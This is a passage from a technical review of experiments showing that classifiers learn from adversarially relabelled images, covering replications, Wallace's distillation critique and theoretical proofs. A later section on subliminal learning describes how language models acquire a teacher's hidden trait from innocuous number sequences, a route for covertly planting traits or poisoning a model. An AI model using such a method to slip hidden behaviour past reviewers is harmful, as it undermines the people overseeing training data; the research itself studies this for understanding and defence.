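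Perturbing only a few pixels gives mixed results. With random targets, the new classifiers beat chance on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but stay at chance on Fashion-MNIST. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't overwrite the features of clothing that fills most of the picture. With deterministic targets, the classifiers score close to zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so they learned the visible content and largely ignored the altered pixels. Only CIFAR-10 stays above chance, at 16.8%, and there the attack could alter up to 150 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. The evidence that sparse perturbations can carry useful information therefore comes mostly from random targets.

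### Perturbing random noise

A photograph can contain traces of its new label by accident. A picture of a frog that receives the label "horse" may have a horse in the background, as Kumano and colleagues point out. They therefore replaced the photographs with images of pure random noise, perturbed each one towards a class drawn at random from all ten, and trained new classifiers on the result. These classifiers never saw a digit, a shoe or a truck before the test:

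| Limit | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |
| L-infinity | 31.9% | 26.2% | 9.7% |
| Few pixels | 33.2% | 26.2% | 9.9% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the perturbations alone raise accuracy to around 30%. The training pictures contain no accidental content that could explain this. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy is even higher with a few altered pixels on noise than with the same number on photographs, presumably because noise has no competing object. Enlarging the training sets from 60,000 images to as many as 1.2 million raised accuracy in several cases and hardly changed it in others.

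On CIFAR-10 the method fails, with all three scores at chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too unlike natural photographs for features learned from one to be useful on the other. Alternatively, the source classifier, which was not trained on noise, may respond to it so abnormally that PGD can reach the target class without using any real feature of that class. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

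Noise images also can't be used for the stronger version of the test, because they have no original class and so no visible content that conflicts with the perturbation. A robust feature that leaked into the perturbation would help the new classifier as much as a non-robust one. The 30% scores therefore show that perturbations carry class information, but not whether that information comes from robust or non-robust features.

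### One perturbation for many images

The original algorithm computes a separate perturbation for every image. Park and colleagues compared this with universal perturbations, which many images share. On their ten balanced groups of ImageNet classes, with random targets and an L2 budget of 6, separate perturbations gave a clean accuracy of 74.5% and universal ones 23.2%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 64.3% and 23.3%.

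The 74.5% accuracy replicates the random-target result on larger photographs, without the imbalance that makes the Restricted ImageNet scores hard to interpret. Halving the perturbation budget to 3 raised accuracy slightly, to 76.6%, so larger perturbations were again no better for training. Park and colleagues did not try the full ImageNet collection because computing the perturbations would have taken too long.

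They then varied how many images shared a perturbation:

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the new classifier | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Sharing a perturbation between just two images lowered accuracy by 17 points. Separate perturbations with half the budget still gave 76.6%, so splitting the budget between the two images can't explain the drop. Park and colleagues suspect that a shared perturbation has to deal with different non-robust features in each image. Using more similar images helped only a little. Universal perturbations gave 27.1% when all the images came from a single narrow class, such as one breed of dog.

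When magnified, universal perturbations show patches that look like birds, dogs' heads or the outlines of cars, while perturbations made separately for each image look like noise. These shapes become obvious only when about 64 or more images share a perturbation, and by then most of the training benefit is gone. So people can't recognise most of the information that trains a new classifier well.

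A perturbation's power over a network also doesn't indicate how useful it is for training. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found that a universal perturbation can dominate a network's output so thoroughly that the photograph acts like noise, but they trained no new classifiers on such images. Transfer to other networks is again the better guide, and in tests by Park and colleagues, universal perturbations fooled other networks much less often than perturbations made separately for each image.

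### Networks that learn without labels

All the new classifiers so far learned from images and labels together. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from images by solving a task that needs no labels. Researchers then keep the network fixed and use labels to train a linear classifier on its internal outputs. If non-robust features are real properties of images, one might expect such a network to learn them too.

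Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested three such methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes:

- contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture
- masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches of a picture
- diffusion, where it removes random noise from a picture.

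They used the feature-matching method described earlier instead of the relabelling algorithm. It alters each picture so that its features in a standard network match those of a second picture, then gives it the second picture's label. With a budget of 0.5, the labels look just as wrong to people. For comparison, they made another set using an adversarially trained network and no limit on the changes, so those images visibly resemble their labelled class.

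Li and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the training methods was 0.307 with the non-robust images and 0.791 with the robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found the two kinds of image about equally good for ordinary supervised training, with 87.7% accuracy for the non-robust images and 85.4% for the robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training and should not count as real features.

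The measurements show a real limit on the original finding, but the conclusion goes too far. Predicting a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels does little to help a network fill in hidden patches. Learning the visible object helps much more, but in the non-robust images that object has nothing to do with the label, while in the robust images the two agree. Much of the difference between 0.307 and 0.791 may therefore reflect what each task trains a network to detect, since a pattern can predict the class of natural photographs and still be of no use for reconstructing them.

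The masked-image network was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Both the training task and the design changed, so its result doesn't show that transformers in general fail on relabelled images. A transformer trained with labels on the deterministic-target set would be the right comparison.

Li and colleagues also reversed the question and computed perturbations from self-supervised networks. They started from random noise and altered it to suit each method's own training task. New networks then scored as follows on clean CIFAR-10 images:

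| Source of the perturbations | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The 60.0% result shows that a network can learn a good deal from such images in a first stage of training without labels, if the perturbations come from a network trained in the same way. This match doesn't always make much difference, since perturbations from the masked-image network were almost as useful for contrastive learning as for masked-image learning.

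Attacks show a similar pattern. Perturbations from a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to other supervised designs but poorly to networks trained by other methods, even when the design was the same. The poor transfer is partly due to details of the training task. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's output for the perturbed image away from its output for the original, reduced it to 33.2%.

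## Is the new classifier just copying the old one?

The source classifier learned from correct labels, and its gradients determine every perturbation in the relabelled sets. A new classifier might therefore do well on clean photographs only because the perturbations encode what the source classifier learned. Wallace (2019) made this argument in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the experiment. He called this process an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another.

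### Distillation

Distillation is normally a way to save computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match the probability that a large network gives to every class. The probabilities of the wrong classes are useful because they reflect how the large network generalises. It might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of being a carrot. Such small probabilities barely affect the loss, so the researchers enlarged them:

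$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, and a higher "temperature" $T$ spreads the probabilities $q_i$ more evenly. Suppose a picture of a dog gets scores of 10 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At $T = 5$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the small network can easily learn that this dog looks more like a cat than like a truck.

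Distillation can even teach the small network to recognise a class missing from its training set. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training set of handwritten digits. The network still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they added a constant, chosen to give the best test results, to its score for "3".

The relabelled sets come with one class per image and no probabilities, but training on them is still distillation in a precise sense. PGD alters each image until the source classifier $f$ answers with the target class, so $t = f(x_{adv})$. The loss of a new classifier $g$ is then

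$$L(g, x_{adv}, t) = L\big(g, x_{adv}, f(x_{adv})\big),$$

which is lowest when $g$ gives the same answers as $f$. The source classifier would itself be an almost perfect solution to both relabelled sets, and it scores 95.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The disagreement is over what the new classifier copies from it, and why the copy works on new photographs.

### Wallace's experiments

Wallace first showed that a network can learn the right classes from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training set, which gave it 62.5% accuracy on the training images and 63.1% on the test images. He then had this network label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new, randomly initialised ResNet-18 trained for 50 passes on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

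The information must be in which wrong label each picture received. If the wrong labels were random, a classifier could learn from them only that pictures of dogs, for example, are never labelled "dog", which would push its accuracy below 10%.

His second example has only two dimensions, so the decision boundary can be drawn. He placed 32 random points in a square, gave each one a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's answers, and trained a new network on the moved points with the changed answers as labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Someone guessing would do at least that well about once in a hundred attempts. Each moved point lies close to its original but has the opposite label, so a network that gave nearby points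 the same answer would score below half.

This example shows copying clearly, because random labels leave nothing else to learn. The new network recovered labels that the old one had memorised, but neither network could predict the labels of fresh random points better than chance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the classifiers trained on relabelled photographs succeed on test images that no network trained on, so memorised labels can't explain their scores.

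In the third experiment, the training images were unrelated to the task. Wallace trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label the Fashion-MNIST training images. The labels make no sense to people. For example, a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these clothing images and their labels correctly classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits. When he rescaled the clothing images to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

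Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is one case of learning from a model's errors, and that such learning does not require the perturbations. His experiments establish the second point. They also show that a classifier can learn the right classes, for reasons unrelated to adversarial perturbations, from a training set that looks entirely mislabelled.

### What natural mistakes have in common

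The perturbations in the relabelled sets could still have an effect that natural mistakes do not. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how a new network could learn something useful from the half-trained network's errors. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this mistake also learns to associate green with "frog", which is often right.

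Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of frogs and horses, and 80% of the frogs but only 20% of the horses have a green background. A network that answers "frog" for every green picture and "horse" for every other picture is right 80% of the time. It mislabels the horses on green as "frog" and the frogs on other backgrounds as "horse". Among these mistakes, green always goes with "frog". A new network that trains only on them and learns this rule scores 80% on clean pictures, although every label it trained on was wrong.

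A green background is easy to see, and a perturbation with a budget of 0.5 can't add or remove it, so it is a robust feature. Non-robust features may therefore contribute little or nothing to the 49.7% accuracy from training on natural mistakes.

Under the deterministic rule, this feature misleads the learner, like any robust feature. In the frog-and-horse example, four out of five green pictures would have the label "horse", and a network that relied on green would get only 20% of clean pictures right. So a visible trait that a picture happens to share with the wrong class can explain Wallace's first result, but not the 43.7% from the deterministic-target set.

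### Copying parameters or copying features

In principle, a training set could encode the source classifier's parameters directly. Ilyas and colleagues mention a technique called dataset distillation, which does something similar by constructing a few unnatural-looking images whose gradients push a network towards chosen parameter values.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying of this kind cannot explain their results, because the relabelled images also work for networks of other designs. The parameters of a ResNet-50 have no counterpart in a network with different layers. This argument is sound, and it would largely hold even for a second ResNet-50, because that network starts from its own random parameters.

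The remaining possibility is that the new classifier copies the source classifier's features, meaning that it responds to the same patterns in images. Engstrom and colleagues say this is their own hypothesis, since copied quirks would not help it classify clean photographs. They add that ordinary training could also be called distillation, since the network learns its features from the people who labelled the images.

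They also use Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations as evidence against the idea that matching the source classifier's answers is enough. The attacked network would fit that training set almost perfectly too, but the new classifiers mostly learned the visible content instead. A theory based only on distillation therefore can't predict which relabelled sets will work, because that also depends on which of the source classifier's patterns another network will pick up.

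### How much does a perturbation reveal?

Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that a training set contains enough answers to determine a whole network. A linear classifier has few parameters, so a modest number of labelled points can be enough to recover it. A neural network is flexible enough to fit almost any labels on its training set, so its answers there don't determine how it behaves on other inputs. They report that earlier researchers could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

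The research they cite also partly supports the other side. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how many requests someone needs to recover a hidden model from its gradients with respect to the input. For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$, so one request reveals the whole model. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ input values, they proved that about $h \log h$ gradients are enough under mild conditions, whereas plain outputs require at least on the order of $dh$ requests. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, gradients also reduced the number of requests by orders of magnitude.

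A PGD perturbation is built from gradients of this kind. Each relabelled image therefore holds much more information about the source classifier than its label does, but that information is mixed into a photograph, and standard training isn't designed to extract it. With random targets, the photographs under each label average out and the perturbations remain. If the source classifier were linear, a new one could recover its weights from the perturbations, including the weights on robust features. This would be an extreme case of leakage, so it can't explain the 43.7% from the deterministic-target set.

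Another way to look for copying would be to examine the roughly 470 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the source classifier gets wrong. If the new classifier copies this particular network, it should repeat those errors more often than the errors of another normally trained ResNet-50. If it has learned patterns that all such networks use, the two rates should be similar. Wallace's comment and the replies to it contain no such comparison.

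### Do the features belong to the data?

Both sides accept that the new classifier learns features from the source classifier, and that these features work on photographs neither network has seen. Wallace emphasizes that the information comes from the trained model, while the MIT group emphasizes that the model only picks out patterns already in the photographs.

The clothing experiment shows why neither description is complete. Countless functions would label the clothes exactly as the first network did but label digits at random. The new network instead labels more than 90% of digits correctly. It was trained without any pictures of digits, so it must have tended to extend the labels from clothes to digits in much the same way as the first network. Convolutional networks trained by gradient descent plausibly share such tendencies, whatever their random starting parameters.

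Nakkiran wants a definition of non-robust features that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on the family of classifiers or the particular training sample, but he knows of no satisfactory one. Relatedly, Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, and they concede that only some network designs may be able to learn the features responsible.

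Ilyas and colleagues have evidence that the data matter independently of the training method. They altered CIFAR-10 so that the images mainly kept the features an adversarially trained network uses, with labels that look correct to people. After standard training on these images, a ResNet-50 classified 48.2% of test images correctly under attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% after standard training on the originals. The architecture and training method were the same, so the improvement came from the altered images. But an adversarially trained network guided the alterations, and Ilyas and colleagues describe the experiment as a form of distillation.

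The most defensible view is that a pattern's usefulness is a property of the data. A pattern is useful if it predicts the class of new photographs, which the clean test set measures. But many patterns are predictive, and what such networks tend to learn determines which of them end up in the source classifier, and so in the perturbations. The relabelling experiment depends on both the data and the networks' tendencies, and it can't separate their effects because it uses neural networks both to make the images and to learn from them.

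### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues later reported a finding about language models that looks very similar (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025). According to the summary in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model with some trait generates text unrelated to that trait, such as sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then acquires the trait.

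The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues gave a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for cats and had it write number sequences. They then trained the ordinary model on those sequences, and the share of its answers naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 3.1% to 91.1%. When the sequences came from a model without the preference, the share after training was 2.9%.

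As in the relabelling experiment, people see nothing in the training data that relates to what the student learns. But the original explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. Let $\theta_0$ be that starting point and $\Delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

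$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, but it doesn't cover a student that starts from different parameters than the teacher.

An experiment with MNIST shows how much the student's initial parameters can matter. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. It learns to recognise digits with the ten, and the student then learns to reproduce only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. In the version by Li, Ying and colleagues, a student that started from the teacher's initial parameters recognised 75.16% of digits, while one that started from different parameters recognised 9.52%, which is about chance.

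Wallace's network could learn digits from pictures of clothes without sharing the old network's initial weights, because his labels trained the ten digit outputs directly. In the subliminal version, nothing trains the student's digit outputs, so they work only if they already fit the teacher's internal representation. Brockers and colleagues confirmed this by resetting one part of the student at a time. The student stayed at chance when they gave it new random digit outputs, but it still learned with new random hidden layers, provided there were enough extra outputs. This worked even when the student was a convolutional network and the teacher was not. The effect collapsed despite fully shared initial weights when the last hidden layer was very wide, because training moved the output layers too far from their starting values.

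### How much do language models need a shared start?

Most tests with number sequences have found little or no transfer between different language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen. The clearest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and in four of the six tests the preference ended up below its starting level. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, using ordinary written answers instead of numbers. Students based on the teacher's own model improved, but one based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

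Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more widely and did find transfer between different models. They used small language models for which they could vary the starting parameters and the order of the training text separately. Over many training settings, they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in any control student:

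| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares are well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, though it makes a large difference. The medians exclude students that showed no effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

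The gap between same-model and cross-model transfer depends on what the student is trained on. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between models when the teacher answers questions on a wide range of subjects. Richer data may contain patterns that other models can also learn.

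Even number sequences may contain such patterns. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the signal usually depends on accidental connections inside the model. They added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful connections and create new meaningless ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a model through small added matrices. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.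 But Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model by training all the parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole cause.

The relabelling experiment does not depend on a shared starting point in this way. Its new classifiers begin from fresh random parameters, and networks of several designs learn from the same images. These networks all have to classify the same kind of photograph, so a faint pattern that helps to recognise real cats is useful to any of them that can detect it. A teacher's liking for cats, by contrast, is arbitrary, and an unrelated model would not normally acquire it from number sequences.

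Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are a closer match for subliminal learning, since they affect one network and have almost no effect on others. Someone could train a new classifier on those images from the same initial parameters as the attacked network. If its clean accuracy rose well above the 2.8% that Nakkiran found, the shared initial parameters would have let it learn from a signal that has little effect on other networks, as happens in language models.

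## Why can a network learn from perturbations at all?

The experiments show that perturbations carry usable information about the classes, but they don't explain how it gets there or why a new network learns it. Kumano and colleagues proved that perturbations carry this information and that a new network can learn from it, in a simple network with one hidden layer, provided that the training images have almost nothing in common with each other. Their second paper dropped that condition but required a very wide network. Both proofs write a perturbation as a sum of training images and then work out what a new network learns from many such sums.

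### How the training images get into a perturbation

The proof for nearly unrelated images uses two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. It passes on a positive sum unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a fixed fraction $\gamma$. The network adds the outputs of half the hidden units, subtracts those of the other half, and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Training adjusts the hidden units' weights in infinitely small steps and continues forever.

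Such a network can draw a bent boundary between the classes. But Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 that it ends up with a flat one if the training images are nearly orthogonal. To compare two images, multiply their pixel values one by one and add up the products. The result, written $x_n \cdot x_k$, measures their similarity, and it is zero for orthogonal images. (Pixel values can be negative here.) After training on $N$ nearly orthogonal images, the network gives a new image $z$ the sign of

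$$S(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z),$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive and lie within a fixed range. In effect, every training image votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the more similar it is to $z$.

This makes the best attack easy to find. The score $S$ rises fastest in the direction $q = \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k$, which is the same for every image. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards the target class $t_n$ is therefore

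$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, \frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

Each perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with images from one class added and images from the other subtracted. Nearly orthogonal images can't cancel each other out, so the sum retains a component of every training image. Taking more steps, as PGD does, gives the same pattern because the direction never changes.

### What the new network learns

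The new network trains on the images $x_n + \eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies with some new weights $\mu_n$:

$$S_{new}(z) = \sum_n \mu_n t_n\, (x_n + \eta_n)\cdot z = \underbrace{\sum_n \mu_n t_n\, (x_n \cdot z)}_{\text{photographs}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon \Big(\sum_n \mu_n\Big) \frac{S(z)}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbations}}$$

The target $t_n$ cancels out of the perturbation term because it appears there twice, once as the direction of the perturbation and once as the label, and $t_n^2 = 1$. So every perturbation pushes the new network towards the source classifier's answer, whatever label its image received.

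The photograph term contains what the network learns from the visible content under the wrong labels. With random targets, each photograph is as likely to count for one class as for the other, so the contributions largely cancel. If the photographs are all about equally similar to $z$, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of images. The perturbations' contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of images.

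### An example with 10,000 images

Suppose there are 10,000 mutually orthogonal training images of length 1. The weights are then equal, and setting them to 1 doesn't change any answer, so the direction $q$ has length $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Let the budget be 0.02, and let the test image $z$ have length 1 and lie along $q$, the average direction of class +1.

The similarity between $z$ and each training image is 0.01 for class +1 and −0.01 for class −1. The source classifier adds 10,000 terms of 0.01 and gets +100, so it outputs +1. In the relabelled set, each perturbation contributes 0.02, for a total of +200. If the targets are random, the photographs contribute 10,000 terms of 0.01 with random signs, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If every label is flipped, which is the two-class form of the deterministic rule, every photograph counts toward the wrong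 class and together they contribute −100.

| | Random targets | Flipped targets |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | +200 | +200 |
| Photographs | about 0, give or take 1 | −100 |
| Total | about +200 | +100 |

Both new classifiers give the right answer, but the one with flipped targets wins by less.

With flipped targets, the result for this test image extends to all others. Putting $t_n = -y_n$ into the formula gives

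$$S_{new}(z) = (\varepsilon\sqrt{N} - 1)\, S(z).$$

The new classifier agrees with the source classifier on every image if the budget is above $1/\sqrt{N}$, here 0.01, and gives the opposite answer on every image if the budget is below that.

The attack succeeds exactly when $\varepsilon$ exceeds the same threshold, $1/\sqrt{N}$. The perturbation changes the source classifier's score for a training image from $y_n$ to $y_n(1 - \varepsilon\sqrt{N})$, which has the opposite sign only above that threshold. The thresholds match because the source classifier fits the flipped labels if the attack succeeds, and the reversed source classifier fits them if the attack fails.

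At a budget of 0.02, the new classifier is identical to the old one because the perturbation reverses the sign of each training image's component along the direction $q$, and flipping the label cancels that reversal.

This gives a simple version of the distinction between robust and non-robust features. An image's position along $q$ is a useful feature. When the budget is too small to reverse it, the feature is robust on the training images, and the new network learns from the flipped labels to use it the wrong way round. When the budget is large enough to reverse it, the feature is non-robust and the new network learns to use it correctly. The linear learner that failed in the earlier two-feature example fits this pattern. A source classifier trained the same way would have relied mainly on the robust feature, so the perturbation would not have fooled it.

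### Test images the theorem does not cover

Even with random targets, the argument can fail for a test image that nearly copies a training image. Suppose $z$ is the first training image itself. No other photograph resembles it, so the photograph term doesn't average out and equals its random label, $t_1$. The perturbations contribute $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}\,y_1$, which favours the true class but has a magnitude of only 0.5 at a budget of 0.005. The photograph term has magnitude 1, so the new classifier outputs the random label, which is wrong half the time.

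The theorem of Kumano and colleagues therefore excludes images that closely resemble a few training images, unless their weak similarity to the rest is enough to make up for it. They point out that test sets do not usually contain near-copies of training images. The theorem also assumes that the votes in $S(z)$ do not mostly cancel, which roughly means that the source classifier classifies the test image by a clear margin. Under these conditions, the two classifiers agree with probability at least 99.99% as the number of images and the number of pixel values grow without limit.

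Neither restriction applies when the perturbations are added to random noise. The noise is unrelated to the test image, so its contribution stays small for practically any input. Instead, the number of pixel values must exceed the square of the number of noise images. At the size of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, that allows at most 55 noise images.

### How small the budget has to be

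The perturbations all lie along one line, so if they are too long, the perturbed images start to resemble each other and are no longer nearly orthogonal. This limits the budget to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$ for images of length about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For images of length 1, as in the example, the limit is a fraction of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The theorem behind the formula applies only when the similarity between any two images of length 1 is at most $\gamma^3/(3N)$, which is less than 0.000034 for 10,000 images. In the random-target set with a budget of 0.02, two images of the same class that both keep their correct label have a similarity of 0.0008, more than twenty times the limit. The +200 in the table therefore illustrates the formula but is unproven for random targets. The flipped set stays within the limit because mirror images of orthogonal images are still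 orthogonal.

For random targets, the theorem applies in this example only up to a budget of about 0.0015. At that budget, the perturbations contribute +15, which still far outweighs the photographs' contribution of 0, give or take 1. But the attack needs a budget of more than 0.01 to fool the source classifier. The proof therefore covers random-target sets in which the source classifier still assigns every picture to its original class, whereas in the real experiment it confidently assigned them to the target class.

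Large collections of real images can't meet the orthogonality condition. Images that meet it are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more images than there are pixel values in each image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. The 10,000 images in the example would need at least 10,000 values each.

These conditions are sufficient for the result but probably much stronger than necessary. When Kumano and colleagues perturbed 10,000 noise images with only 10,000 pixel values each, a new network still recovered 99% of the source classifier's training labels.

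### Flipped labels in the orthogonal case

The formula for $S_{new}$ holds for any choice of targets, including flipped ones. For targets that are not random, Kumano and colleagues show only that the perturbation and photograph terms grow at the same rate as the images become more numerous or larger. The main theorem does not prove that the perturbations outweigh the photographs in this case, and more data does not settle which term is larger. In the example, both terms scale with $\sqrt{N}$ if the budget stays at $2/\sqrt{N}$, and the ratio remains 200 to 100.

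An appendix to the paper splits each image into a robust and a non-robust part and adds the assumption that the source classifier uses only the non-robust parts. It argues that the perturbation term then grows with $\sqrt{N}$ for suitable test images while the photograph term stays constant, so flipped labels work for large training sets.

This step looks doubtful because the photographs still contain their own non-robust parts. The flipped labels make all of those parts count against the true class, so the photograph term should also grow with $\sqrt{N}$. The assumption does help by lowering the budget needed. If the non-robust part of each image in the example has length $s$, the budget only has to exceed $s/\sqrt{N}$, both for the attack and for training on flipped labels. With $s = 0.1$, the threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A source classifier that relies on faint parts of the image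 is easier to fool, and its perturbations more easily outweigh the wrong labels.

### Wide networks and any kind of data

The later proof makes no assumption about the images and relies on lazy training instead of orthogonality. In a very wide network, each hidden unit contributes so little to the output that training hardly needs to change the unit. Most units that were on for a given image at the start are still on at the end. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model whose features are fixed from the start, so its training can be calculated.

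The attack in this proof is a single gradient step of length $\varepsilon$, while the training of both networks can last for any length of time. Kumano and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, the perturbation of image $x_n$ points along

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n,$$

or in the opposite direction, depending on the target. $T$ is the source classifier's training time. $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ measures how similarly a random hidden unit responds to the two images. If the units ignore negative sums entirely ($\gamma = 0$), it is the probability that a unit is on for both. The perturbation is again a sum of labelled training images, but now it gives more weight to those that resemble the image under attack.

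The remainder $\xi_n$ comes largely from the network's random starting weights. Its length stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow with training time and with the square root of the number of pixel values. The formula therefore allows for quirks of a particular network, but they matter less with longer training and larger images.

The new network gives the same answer as the source classifier on a test image, with high probability, if three conditions hold:

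- The training images, weighted by similarity, vote clearly for one class when the source classifier judges the test image.
- The corresponding vote that reaches the new network through the perturbations is also clear. It has to exceed an error that becomes smaller with longer training, a larger budget and more images.
- Both votes favour the same class.

The votes can differ because they weight the training images differently. The source classifier gives more weight to training images that resemble the test image. The new network receives an average over many perturbations, each weighted towards a different training image. If a few close matches point to one class and most of the training set points to the other, the two networks may disagree.

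Kumano and colleagues give a simpler requirement that guarantees agreement. If all training images are about equally similar or dissimilar to the test image, it is enough for more than a fraction $1/(1+\gamma)$ of them to vote for the same class. This threshold is about 67% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 91% for $\gamma = 0.1$. More pixel values per image help with the two conditions on clear votes, while more images, longer training or a larger budget help only up to a point.

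The result requires a wide network. The number of hidden units has to grow with the square of the number of pixel values and, for the simplest loss, also with the square of the total training time. For CIFAR-10, the first factor alone is about 9.4 million. In tests on artificial data, around 100 units were enough, so this requirement too is much stricter than necessary in practice.

The main theorems assume random targets. More general versions in the appendix allow any targets, including flipped ones, but treat the mislabelled photographs as a disturbance that the perturbations must outweigh. This disturbance shrinks as the number of images grows if the targets are random, but with flipped targets it can be about as large as the source classifier's output. The general theorem then guarantees success only if the perturbation's length is roughly of the same order of magnitude as the image's,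 whereas the perturbations used on CIFAR-10 were at most a few percent of that length. So neither paper proves that the deterministic version should work under realistic conditions.

### How far are these models from a ResNet?

The basic mechanism in the simple models probably carries over to real networks. Perturbations agree with their labels by construction, while the original content of the photographs has no consistent relation to the labels if those are random. This explains why random targets give higher accuracy than deterministic ones, as they did in every repetition that included both on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget. But several experimental results contradict the simple models or are not covered by them.

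In the orthogonal case, every image receives the same perturbation, apart from its sign. Such universal perturbations trained much worse classifiers than image-specific ones in tests by Park and colleagues. Most of what a ResNet learns from relabelled photographs must therefore come from patterns that vary from image to image. In the wide-network theory, perturbations can vary somewhat through $\Phi$, but each is still a blend of whole training images.

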